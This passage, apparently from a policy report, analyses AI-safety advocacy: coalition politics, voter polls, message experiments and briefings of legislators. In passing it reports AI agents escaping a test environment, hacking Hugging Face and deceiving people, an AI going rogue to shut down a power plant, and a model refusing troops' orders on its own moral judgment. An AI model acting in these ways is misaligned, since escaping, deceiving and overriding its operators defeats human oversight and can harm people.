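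The Declaration's organizers kept companies out of the drafting but did not bar them from signing. By late November 2026 the signers included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who later led Microsoft's consumer AI business. Coalition partners can also make their own agreements with companies. The American Federation of Teachers, which signed the Declaration, agreed with Microsoft on rules that keep students' data out of AI training, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, described this as the kind of solution that emerges when Congress does nothing. Such agreements may protect teachers sooner, but a company that has satisfied one partner may face less pressure to accept a law.

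### The dispute over broad alliances

Weingarten's argument for a broad coalition was about votes. She told Nguyen that her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. They would be more nervous if it acted with other unions, religious organizations and some allies from the other party. Demand Progress, a progressive group with a representative in New Orleans, goes further and believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason.

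Some people whose main fear is extinction agree. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written a different statement, but he supported the Statement because he did not want small differences to divide people. Mowshowitz signed for the same reason.

Mowshowitz also explains how a joint campaign can hurt its own cause. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now considers it a mistake. He thinks it weakened the extinction warning that followed, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

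An unpopular partner can do the same. Bannon helps the coalition reach Trump's supporters, but he may drive away Democrats who dislike everything else he stands for. Sanders may have the same effect on Republicans. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas who spoke at the institute's assembly in September, said that friends in his party who favor free enterprise had "scolded" him for raising questions about AI, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, though he did not attribute their criticism to the people he associated with.

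Another fear is that coalition partners will push aside the argument about extinction. The Declaration's wording gives this fear some support, as does Bannon's remark to the same assembly, "We're not doomers." Mowshowitz thinks advocates should say what they believe about extinction even when opponents threaten to turn the issue into a partisan fight. He could sign the Statement and still say this, because it did not require anyone to keep quiet.

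Wiblin warns that a bill broad enough to survive Trump's veto might be too diluted to be very useful. A coalition can have the same problem if the only bill all its partners accept concerns chatbots and children. Parents would gain something valuable, but people worried about superintelligence would have used up their allies' attention on a law that doesn't address it.

A broad coalition therefore helps most when its members agree beforehand on a request about superintelligence itself. The Statement met that standard, although its request was vague. In the Declaration, the same request is one of 33, and members who care most about the others can leave the coalition once they have what they want.

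### What the coalition has done since March 2026

The coalition has grown quickly. NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) reported the support of more than 40 organizations in March, and by late November the institute listed 313 organizations and 908 people. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. NBC and Transformer, which both covered the coalition, disclosed financial links to the institute. The NBC reporter's fellowship came from a center that had received money from the institute, and Transformer's publisher has also received money from it.

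One early result came in March, when Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This gave the institute a working relationship with a conservative government, but it covers protecting families, on which the parties already agree, and not superintelligence.

The Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September was a harder test, because members of Congress had to say what they wanted. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban superintelligence permanently, and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China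 and said, "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs." WKAR found little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate AI. Their requests also conflict, since expelling Chinese researchers would be unlikely to help American diplomats negotiate a treaty.

Lori Trahan appealed to human dignity at the assembly, saying that people are "ends in ourselves". Her bill with Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, would have independent evaluators examine frontier models, so she was using a dignity argument to support a measure usually defended on loss-of-control grounds. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. She told Curi that parents would not trade a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for a bad AI law. An advocate negotiating a larger package would need to know that before offering such a trade.

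It is hard to find members of Congress whom the coalition recruited. Sanders and Trahan were already working on AI. Roy is a more plausible example because he publicly disagreed with Trump's claim that a strong president is the only safeguard AI needs, but disagreeing with Trump is not the same as sponsoring a bill. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Hinton briefed members of Congress that same day, so it is unclear whether the coalition influenced her.

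The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations, now supports joint lobbying and intends to coordinate state, federal and international policy work. Its founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, who founded the technology group Project Liberty. The coalition also wants to design its own AI systems, but groups that want all frontier development to stop may not want to help with that.

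The off-switch principle would be a good first test of whether the partners can endorse the same bill. The kill-switch bills in the Senate and House already have sponsors from both parties. Whatever the limits of a kill switch, a joint endorsement would at least show members of Congress that the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats can ask them to vote the same way.

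## Testing the arguments on voters

Advocates can test the four arguments on voters before taking them to Congress. Researchers have done this with polls, dial tests and randomized experiments. Each method measures something different, and advocates often cite results from one as if it measured what another does.

### What each method can show

A poll measures how many people agree with a particular wording at a particular time, but it does not show whether any argument persuaded them or could persuade others.

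A randomized message test measures how messages change people's answers. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in party, age and everything else, so the message is the likely cause of any large difference in their answers.

In a dial test, a small group of people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. Researchers can see which sentence put them off, and a discussion afterwards can bring out why. But a few small groups can't represent the electorate, and if everyone hears the same script, there is no comparison group.

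In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, chose between pairs of imaginary AI rules whose features varied at random. People chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation, regardless of their left–right ideology. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. These preferences concern AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, though, and the experiment did not test which argument would strengthen them.

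### Polls on regulation by party

Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, a University of Pennsylvania survey asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans answered "too little". Among all adults, 8 percent answered "too much". The question did not mention a specific rule or its possible cost.

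In an April 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). This 12-point gap is smaller than the 22-point gap in the Pennsylvania survey, but the questions differ too much to show that the parties moved apart. In the 2025 poll, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans also said AI would threaten the future of humanity. The poll did not define the threat, so some of them may have been thinking of lost jobs or false information.

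The gap between the parties also varies with the subject. In the summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years. On children's safety online, the figures were 66 and 57 percent, so an argument about children starts with a smaller partisan gap than one about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did not ask about losing control of AI.

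Democrats and Republicans are closer on whether the government should do more about AI than on who should do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the center's earlier survey, which asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues tested, but it is far larger than the 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little. A legislator who sees only the 24-point gap could be surprised by how voters react to a bill with a party leader's name attached.

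Figures for small groups need care. The center's press release said that in the spring, 72 percent of independents wanted more regulation, but its detailed tables gave 61 percent. The difference may be because the tables include people who did not state a party among the independents. That combined group had only 162 people.

### Why agreement may not decide votes

The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Voters can want stricter rules on AI and still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

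In a hypothetical district of 100 voters, 70 want stricter AI rules and 30 do not. Two of the 70 would change their vote over AI, but so would four of the 30, because they expect jobs from a new data center. A legislator who sides with the 70 would gain two votes and lose four.

Asking people to do something is a better test of how much they care. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey that offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of three petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Some of the rest may have been tired, because the link came at the end of a long survey. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that people who say in a poll that they would act will do so.

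AI probably mattered more to voters by November 2026 than in January. The NBC exit poll also suggests this, but the pollsters asked about AI and data centers separately from other issues, and most issues look important when people don't have to rank them.

### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious held two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends presenting the case for safety rules in this order:

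1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and lost privacy.
2. An emerging problem: OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment, hacking Hugging Face and deceiving people.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Government action, on the ground that the companies have not taken safety seriously.

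The researchers expected participants to be more willing to consider warnings of catastrophe after hearing familiar complaints about AI. This did not work well enough in July. Participants accepted the current problems, but the script then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious did not explain the difference, though several Republican senators later suspected that similar warnings served the companies' own interests.

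The researchers then rewrote the script.

| Part of the script | July | August | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophe | Warnings from company chiefs | The Hugging Face attack | Participants stopped dismissing catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified |
| Effect of AI on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanizing | The new line scored much better, slightly more so with liberals |
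| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged | Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films |

The claim that AI makes people dumber failed because users did not think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about its effect on children's education. Calling AI "dehumanizing" criticizes the technology without insulting the listener. The word's success is encouraging for the human dignity argument, but it can describe anything from a chatbot girlfriend to an automated phone line, so the result does not show that participants think superintelligence would wrong people.

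Engagious credits the Hugging Face story with a "sizable persuasive effect". It may be right, since most participants had not heard of the attack and now had a real event to consider. But the script changed in at least three ways at once. Admitting that AI risk sounds like Hollywood could by itself have made skeptics more receptive, and so could removing three billionaires. The firm also doesn't say whether the same people took part in both rounds. It could have isolated the effect of the attack by playing different groups two August scripts that were identical except that one kept the warnings from company chiefs.

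The last session took place six days before METR published its detailed account of the attack, so participants judged an early version of the story. By the autumn, many voters had heard about the attack from politicians, and people who first learn of it from a leader they distrust may react differently from those who first hear of it in a focus group.

Engagious does not say who paid for the research. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", which suggests the client wanted safety rules. It also does not give the size of each group or publish the dial scores, so readers cannot check its summary.

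Participants backed six measures:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a kill switch
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

In July, voters supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants mandatory incident reports may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. The finding is less useful to advocates of a ban on superintelligence, which was not one of the six.

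Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that domestic rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

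The opposition script did badly with participants, who did not believe its promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. Opponents with their own money at stake would presumably write a better script. They could start with medicine, because 57 percent of adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey expected AI to help medical research, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Voters might believe a modest claim about new drugs even though participants did not believe a promise of vastly longer lives.

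### Quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and extra participants in five Republican states and Michigan. The survey showed voters quotations from well-known people in random order, without naming the speakers.

| Speaker | What the quotation said | Voters who agreed |
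|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must make moral discernment part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and is installing a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country must cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

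Removing the names was sensible, because Democrats who dislike Hawley might reject a sentence from him that they would accept from a union leader. But voters in a campaign would know the words were Hawley's, and that party cue could change the result.

The ranking does not measure the strength of the underlying arguments. The pope asked engineers to act with a conscience and proposed no law, so voters could agree with him without committing to any policy. Hawley made a much harsher claim, that AI "works to undermine America", and combined economic concentration with the worth of the common man, so it is impossible to tell which part voters liked. Sacks's quotation was about the race to lead in AI, but none of the five quotations included a warning about losing control of it.

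Toscano and Stone published only combined results for all voters, so the test does not show whether Hawley's words appealed to Democrats or the pope's to Republicans. The pope's lead is encouraging for a bipartisan appeal to conscience, but 60 percent of all voters could include similar majorities of both parties or far more of one party than the other.

The institute has campaigned against preemption and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its researchers said they had worded the questions neutrally, and cited participants who complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who hate AI may think even a fair question favors the industry.

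Another part of the survey compared the dangers more directly. Seventy percent of voters said a company should be liable if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it instructed a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters were about as willing to hold a company liable for losing control of its system as for misuse or harm to a child. But the examples all described damage that had already happened, so they did not test the hardest step in the loss-of-control argument, which is persuading people that such damage will happen.

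The researchers did report results by party for a randomized experiment in which each participant considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who supported preemption, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about them.

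In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters turned against candidates of their own party who supported preemption. The researchers divided the country this way only after noticing that Republicans in the states they had chosen differed from those elsewhere, so the finding should be tested again. They also advised taking what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". None of the three positions concerned superintelligence.

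### How large a message test has to be

Two groups can give different answers by chance even if both messages are equally persuasive. Suppose researchers show 500 people a message about jobs and another 500 a message about losing control of AI. They then ask everyone whether the government should test frontier models, and about half of each group says yes. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the difference between the groups, is:

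√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a threshold of 6.2 points here. If the jobs message gets 54 percent and the other gets 50, the gap is too small to show that either is better.

A test of this size would also miss a real difference of 6.2 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold for statistical significance. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the difference would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 9 points, and few political messages differ by that much.

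The same calculation gives a rough idea of what tests of other sizes could find:

| People per group | Example | Real difference it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half the participants in an experiment with 40 people | 44 points |
| 25 | Wilson's pilot study | 40 points |
| 500 | The example above | 9 points |
| 2,650 | The smallest group in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues | 4 points |

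Two experiments on international cooperation, with 39 and 40 Americans, illustrate the problem. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence. In the second, they imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed support for cooperation, but experiments this small would miss almost any realistic effect. Support also had little room to rise, because participants' average agreement that no single country should control superintelligence was already above 6 on a 7-point scale.

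Very large differences can show up even in small samples. In the second experiment, 90 percent of conservatives authorized the attack, compared with 20 percent of liberals. Yet the two groups gave similar answers about cooperation, so people who agree with a treaty in principle may act very differently in a crisis.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned each of 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported experts' warnings, another explained how an AI could pursue its goals too literally, a third compared superintelligence to a familiar situation, and the fourth told a story about people gradually losing control. The story did best at raising concern and the explanation of goals did worst, but differences at least this large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time if all four texts were equally persuasive.

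After reading, 79 percent of the participants said they had become more concerned. The pilot had no comparison group that read nothing, and it relied on participants' own reports of whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. Twenty participants were the researcher's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging. Wilson's conclusion that short texts can easily change opinion is stronger than this evidence supports.

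Testing more messages also raises the risk of a false positive. Four arguments make six possible pairs. Even if all four were equally persuasive, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one pair showed a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. An advocate who reports only that pair could mistake a chance difference for evidence that one argument is more persuasive.

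### A large test of the argument about jobs

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues was big enough to detect fairly small effects. Before offering the petitions, they randomly assigned participants to read either a statement from an imaginary politician or no statement. The politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity in one version, predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in another, and presented both possibilities in a third.

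Among people who read neither statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and people who read it were 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention by 2.6 points. These results were similar in all three countries.

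A warning about jobs can therefore make people want the government to act, but it did much less to make them agree on what the government should do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, produced small and similar increases in support for redistribution, education and regulation of big technology companies.

The pessimistic statement also had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that politicizing AI discourages people from taking action. This overstates their result, because the pessimistic statement was the only one that resembled an advocate's warning, and it did not measurably discourage people from signing.

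About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in the policies people wanted. A single message may therefore have little effect on a vote two months later. The experiment did not test repeated messages, which real campaigns use. It has not been peer reviewed, and its participants answered before the incidents of 2026.

None of these experiments compared the four arguments with one another. Battiston and colleagues tested only the argument about jobs, all four of Wilson's texts were about dangerous AI, and Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was about military competition with China. Ranking the arguments by comparing these results would be a mistake, because the studies used different questions in different years.

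A fair comparison would present all four arguments at the same length, from the same unnamed speaker and about the same proposed law. It would also include a group that read no argument, and question everyone again some weeks later. Detecting differences of 3 points would take about 4,400 people in each of the five groups, or 22,000 in total. A campaign that can afford only 500 people per group could still find out whether one of its messages was far worse than the rest.

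## What moves legislators: experiments and briefings

Legislators are harder to study than voters because there are far fewer of them, staff handle much of their mail, and they often have political reasons to keep their views vague. A few researchers have run experiments on state legislators, and advocates have published accounts of hundreds of meetings with lawmakers and staff in Washington and London. The largest experiment measured clicks on links rather than positions or votes. The advocates' accounts deal more directly with whether a lawmaker will take a public stand on superintelligence, which is what campaigners want to know, but the advocates have a cause to promote.

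### An email to every state legislator

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six emails, all of which included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

| | Economic and geopolitical frame | Social and ethical frame |
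|---|---|---|
| Story | For example, growing competition between the United States and China | For example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Facts about AI, with a fact sheet | Facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Control | The think tank's background and a link to its website | The think tank's background and a link to its website |

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff give the figure for stories as 30 percent, perhaps from rounding, and treat stories and expert information as equally effective. The two frames also did equally well, regardless of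 the legislator's party.

These percentages are relative to the control group, and neither the study's abstract nor the article gives the share of control offices that engaged, so readers can't work out how many more offices engaged. If 20 in every thousand control offices engaged, expert information would have added about 6 per thousand and a story about 7. If 200 did, the gains would be 56 and 68. An advocate would need to know which case is closer to decide whether an email campaign is worth the work.

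The missing share also affects how to interpret the tie between the frames. About 3,650 offices received each frame. If a tenth of them engaged, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 2 percentage points, or a fifth of the engagement rate. It therefore rules out a large advantage for either frame but could have missed a modest one.

In 2021, at least, Republican offices clicked on a link in an email about AI's ethical effects about as often as in one about economics and competition. That result is still useful to advocates who assume Republicans will only listen to an argument about China. It doesn't show that the offices agreed with the email, since a staff member may have clicked the link, and people sometimes open links because they expect to disagree.

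Offices engaged more in better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. Congress has plenty of staff, which would predict more engagement, but by the end of 2026 it had also heard a great deal about AI, which would predict less. The experiment took place before ChatGPT's release and measured attention to a single email. It tested no message about superintelligence, so it can't show whether the loss-of-control argument would have done as well as the others.

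### Public discussion and what Congress repeats

An email puts an argument directly in front of an office. Advocates also hope that legislators will pick up what the public is talking about, which is what Schiff examined in his study of tweets from 2017 to 2019. He estimated how many more AI tweets members of Congress posted in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about the same subject. ("Unusually often" here means one standard deviation more than normal.)

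| Subject of the tweets | Normal number from Congress per week | Extra tweets in a busy week | Increase | How often chance alone would produce an effect this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.7 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Economic innovation | 2.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 2.0 | 0.3 | 13% | 15% |
| International competition | 0.8 | Almost none | 4% | 73% |

The estimate for ethics is positive but too uncertain to count as evidence of public influence. It also doesn't show that members ignored the public's ethical concerns, and Schiff thought the public might have some influence in this area now or later. The result is clearer for competition, where members tweeted more and more about rivalry with China and the public seems to have had almost no influence on the increase.

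Ethics also grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half during those three years, while it stayed below a tenth of the public's. Members must have picked up their interest in ethics from someone other than the public, possibly researchers, civil society groups or the press.

Schiff warned that the results did not prove cause and effect, because a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet. His sample was made up of people who had used the hashtag for AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters. He did not track AI safety separately, though he noted that it had since become more prominent.

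Together, the two studies suggest that an advocate with an ethical concern should take it directly to legislative offices instead of waiting for public discussion to reach them. This inference is tentative because one study covered state legislatures and the other Congress, and they measured different responses, clicks and tweets.

### The experiment nobody has run on Congress

No published experiment appears to have compared the four arguments on members of Congress or their staff. The closest model is an experiment that the political scientist Adam Zelizer ran in a Southern state legislature while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills and meeting about 75 legislators in person. He briefed each on four randomly chosen bills to see how the information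 changed their positions.

Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) used field experiments to study staff briefings, cues from other legislators and group deliberation. The Niskanen Center introduced his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, the experiments dealt with information about bills and did not compare different ways of framing the same danger.

Someone could adapt Zelizer's design to AI by giving each congressional office one of the four arguments at random and recording what the member did afterwards. But Congress has only 535 voting members, so each group would have about 134. By the method used above for message tests, groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 17 percentage points. Zelizer got more observations from his small legislature by briefing each member on several bills. That would work badly here, because an office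 that had already heard the argument about China could not give a fresh reaction to the one about loss of control.

Staff also talk to one another, so the arguments would spread between the groups. And few campaigns that believed in one argument would agree to withhold it from three-quarters of Congress. For now, claims about which argument works best on Congress are based on experience.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

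The most detailed account of that kind of experience comes from ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met a parliamentarian in person at 126 of them and only staff at the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 percent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 percent. Most of the others sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

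At these meetings ControlAI sought support for a short statement. According to its first sentence, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the rest of the statement, supporters praise specialized AI for science and medicine, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

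Members of Parliament and staff who saw an early version of ControlAI's statement told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Cautious advocates in Washington might hear the same advice, and this result is good evidence against it.

It is weaker evidence that the signers expect extinction, because the sentence describes what experts have said and a parliamentarian could support it without making any prediction. The statement also combines extinction with national security and the benefits of ordinary AI, so nobody can tell which part persuaded which signer. It contains no call for a ban. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to a ban as parliamentarians learned more, and that some have since called for one publicly.

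She found that meetings with different parties mostly felt similar, though she had expected them to differ. Party mattered less to how a meeting went than whether the parliamentarian had a background in computing, an interest in problems that require coordination, such as climate change, or a child working in technology. Seniority sometimes mattered more than party too. This is her impression from attending all the meetings, and she doesn't give the share of each party that signed.

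The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had nobody to point to if colleagues mocked them. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce ControlAI to others, and meetings became easier to arrange. Advocates who give up after a few refusals may therefore be stopping at the hardest stage. But García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, so the growth can't all be due to the briefings.

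### An assessment by ControlAI's allies

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-writer compare this campaign with eight others in British politics and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding. Their assessment is not independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The writers disclose all of this and invite criticism.

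They count 125 signers by 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the British Parliament. Among parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, 48.5 percent signed. A year earlier, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported a rate of one in three. The increase may have come from better briefings, lawmakers being reassured by the names already on the list, or events in the news.

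ControlAI gained signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that recruited 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. But Zero Hour asked them to back a specific bill, which is a bigger commitment than signing a statement.

The comparison between ControlAI and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on British membership of the European Union, depends on which legislators are counted. The Pledge signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about 12 months. ControlAI had 125 signers after 16 months, but 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and the rest were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were members of the Commons. The Pledge therefore signed up members of the Commons more than twice as fast. It also had advantages that ControlAI lacked, since 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum and Boris Johnson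 signed within ten days.

The campaign has had some effect on what Parliament discusses. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members of the Commons proposed an amendment, drafted with help from ControlAI, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

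### Why Westminster may not predict Washington

Of the parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting, 48.5 percent signed up. Those who accepted were probably more interested in AI risk than those who ignored the email, so the rate would likely fall if ControlAI briefed every parliamentarian. By lgonza's estimate, the signers make up 8.9 percent of all the country's parliamentarians.

The main accounts of these meetings come from the people who ran them. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a briefing wasted their time, so she looks for things they do, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. The signatures are her most reliable evidence because they are public. Her explanation of why people signed is less reliable because nobody interviewed the parliamentarians separately.

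Signatures are also harder to get in the United States than in Britain. ControlAI's British statement asks the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a member of the governing party could sign without appearing disloyal. A Republican who warns of extinction contradicts a president who has called the issue a "hoax". More than half of the British lawmakers García Martínez met also risked less by signing, because they sat either in the Lords, whose members don't face elections, or in a devolved legislature with no vote on British law.

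In Washington, ControlAI mostly meets with staff. According to the assessment, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. A staff member who is convinced still has to persuade the member, probably in a few minutes and without the advocate in the room, so the argument has to remain convincing when someone else retells it.

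ControlAI also asks for more in the United States than in Britain. It briefs American lawmakers on the need for a global prohibition and says it does not support measures that leave the extinction risk unchanged, such as a moratorium on data centers. It reports more than 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025 and more than 195,000 messages from constituents. Neither its page nor the assessment reports what the American offices did after the briefings or how responses differed by party. Until ControlAI publishes such results, its British success is a reason to try the method in Congress but weak evidence of how many members would respond.

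### What advocates have learned in Washington

Other advocates have also found it fairly easy to get meetings about AI in Congress. One had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, around the time of Sam Altman's first Senate testimony, according to Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. The Center for AI Policy, founded that June, held 406 congressional meetings in less than two years.

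Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, gave that figure in an appeal for money to keep the center open, so he had reason to present its work favorably. He admits that meetings alone prove little, because offices find it easier to humor an unwelcome group than to offend it. As better evidence, he says that senior staff routinely asked the center for advice and that three offices accepted its edits to their bills. He couldn't name the offices without breaking their confidence, so outsiders can't check the claim.

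None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, and he may be right. Still, the meetings produced one accepted edit for every 135 held. They had other purposes, such as building relationships that might matter after an AI disaster, but a donor would have to take the value of those on trust.

Green-Lowe found that many staff had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the case made calmly. They also often asked what other groups thought of the center's policy, because most offices want to support only bills that have a good chance of passing. Advocates therefore need to know where groups such as unions and chipmakers stand, as well as how to explain technical ideas such as recursive self-improvement.

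Kiri Wagstaff received such visits while advising Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on AI in 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). Her office drew up a list of ideas for bills, Kelly chose among them, and the staff looked for partners in both parties. One result was a bill with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, for a public campaign to teach consumers about AI. Wagstaff concluded that Congress was eager for technical expertise and that individuals could have a large influence. Her optimism may not apply to a limit on superintelligence, which is much more contentious than that bill.

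Members of Congress have a wider range of worries about AI than any briefing covers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set up guardrails before "the house is on fire".

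Two other members had nearly opposite fears about AI in war. Virginia Republican John McGuire worried that a model might stop American troops from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral, while Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari worried about the administration's use of AI in the Iran war. Others brought up pornographic fakes and government workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. An advocate with a prepared speech about extinction would have suited Crane, but might have missed that McGuire was already worried about AI that disobeys orders.

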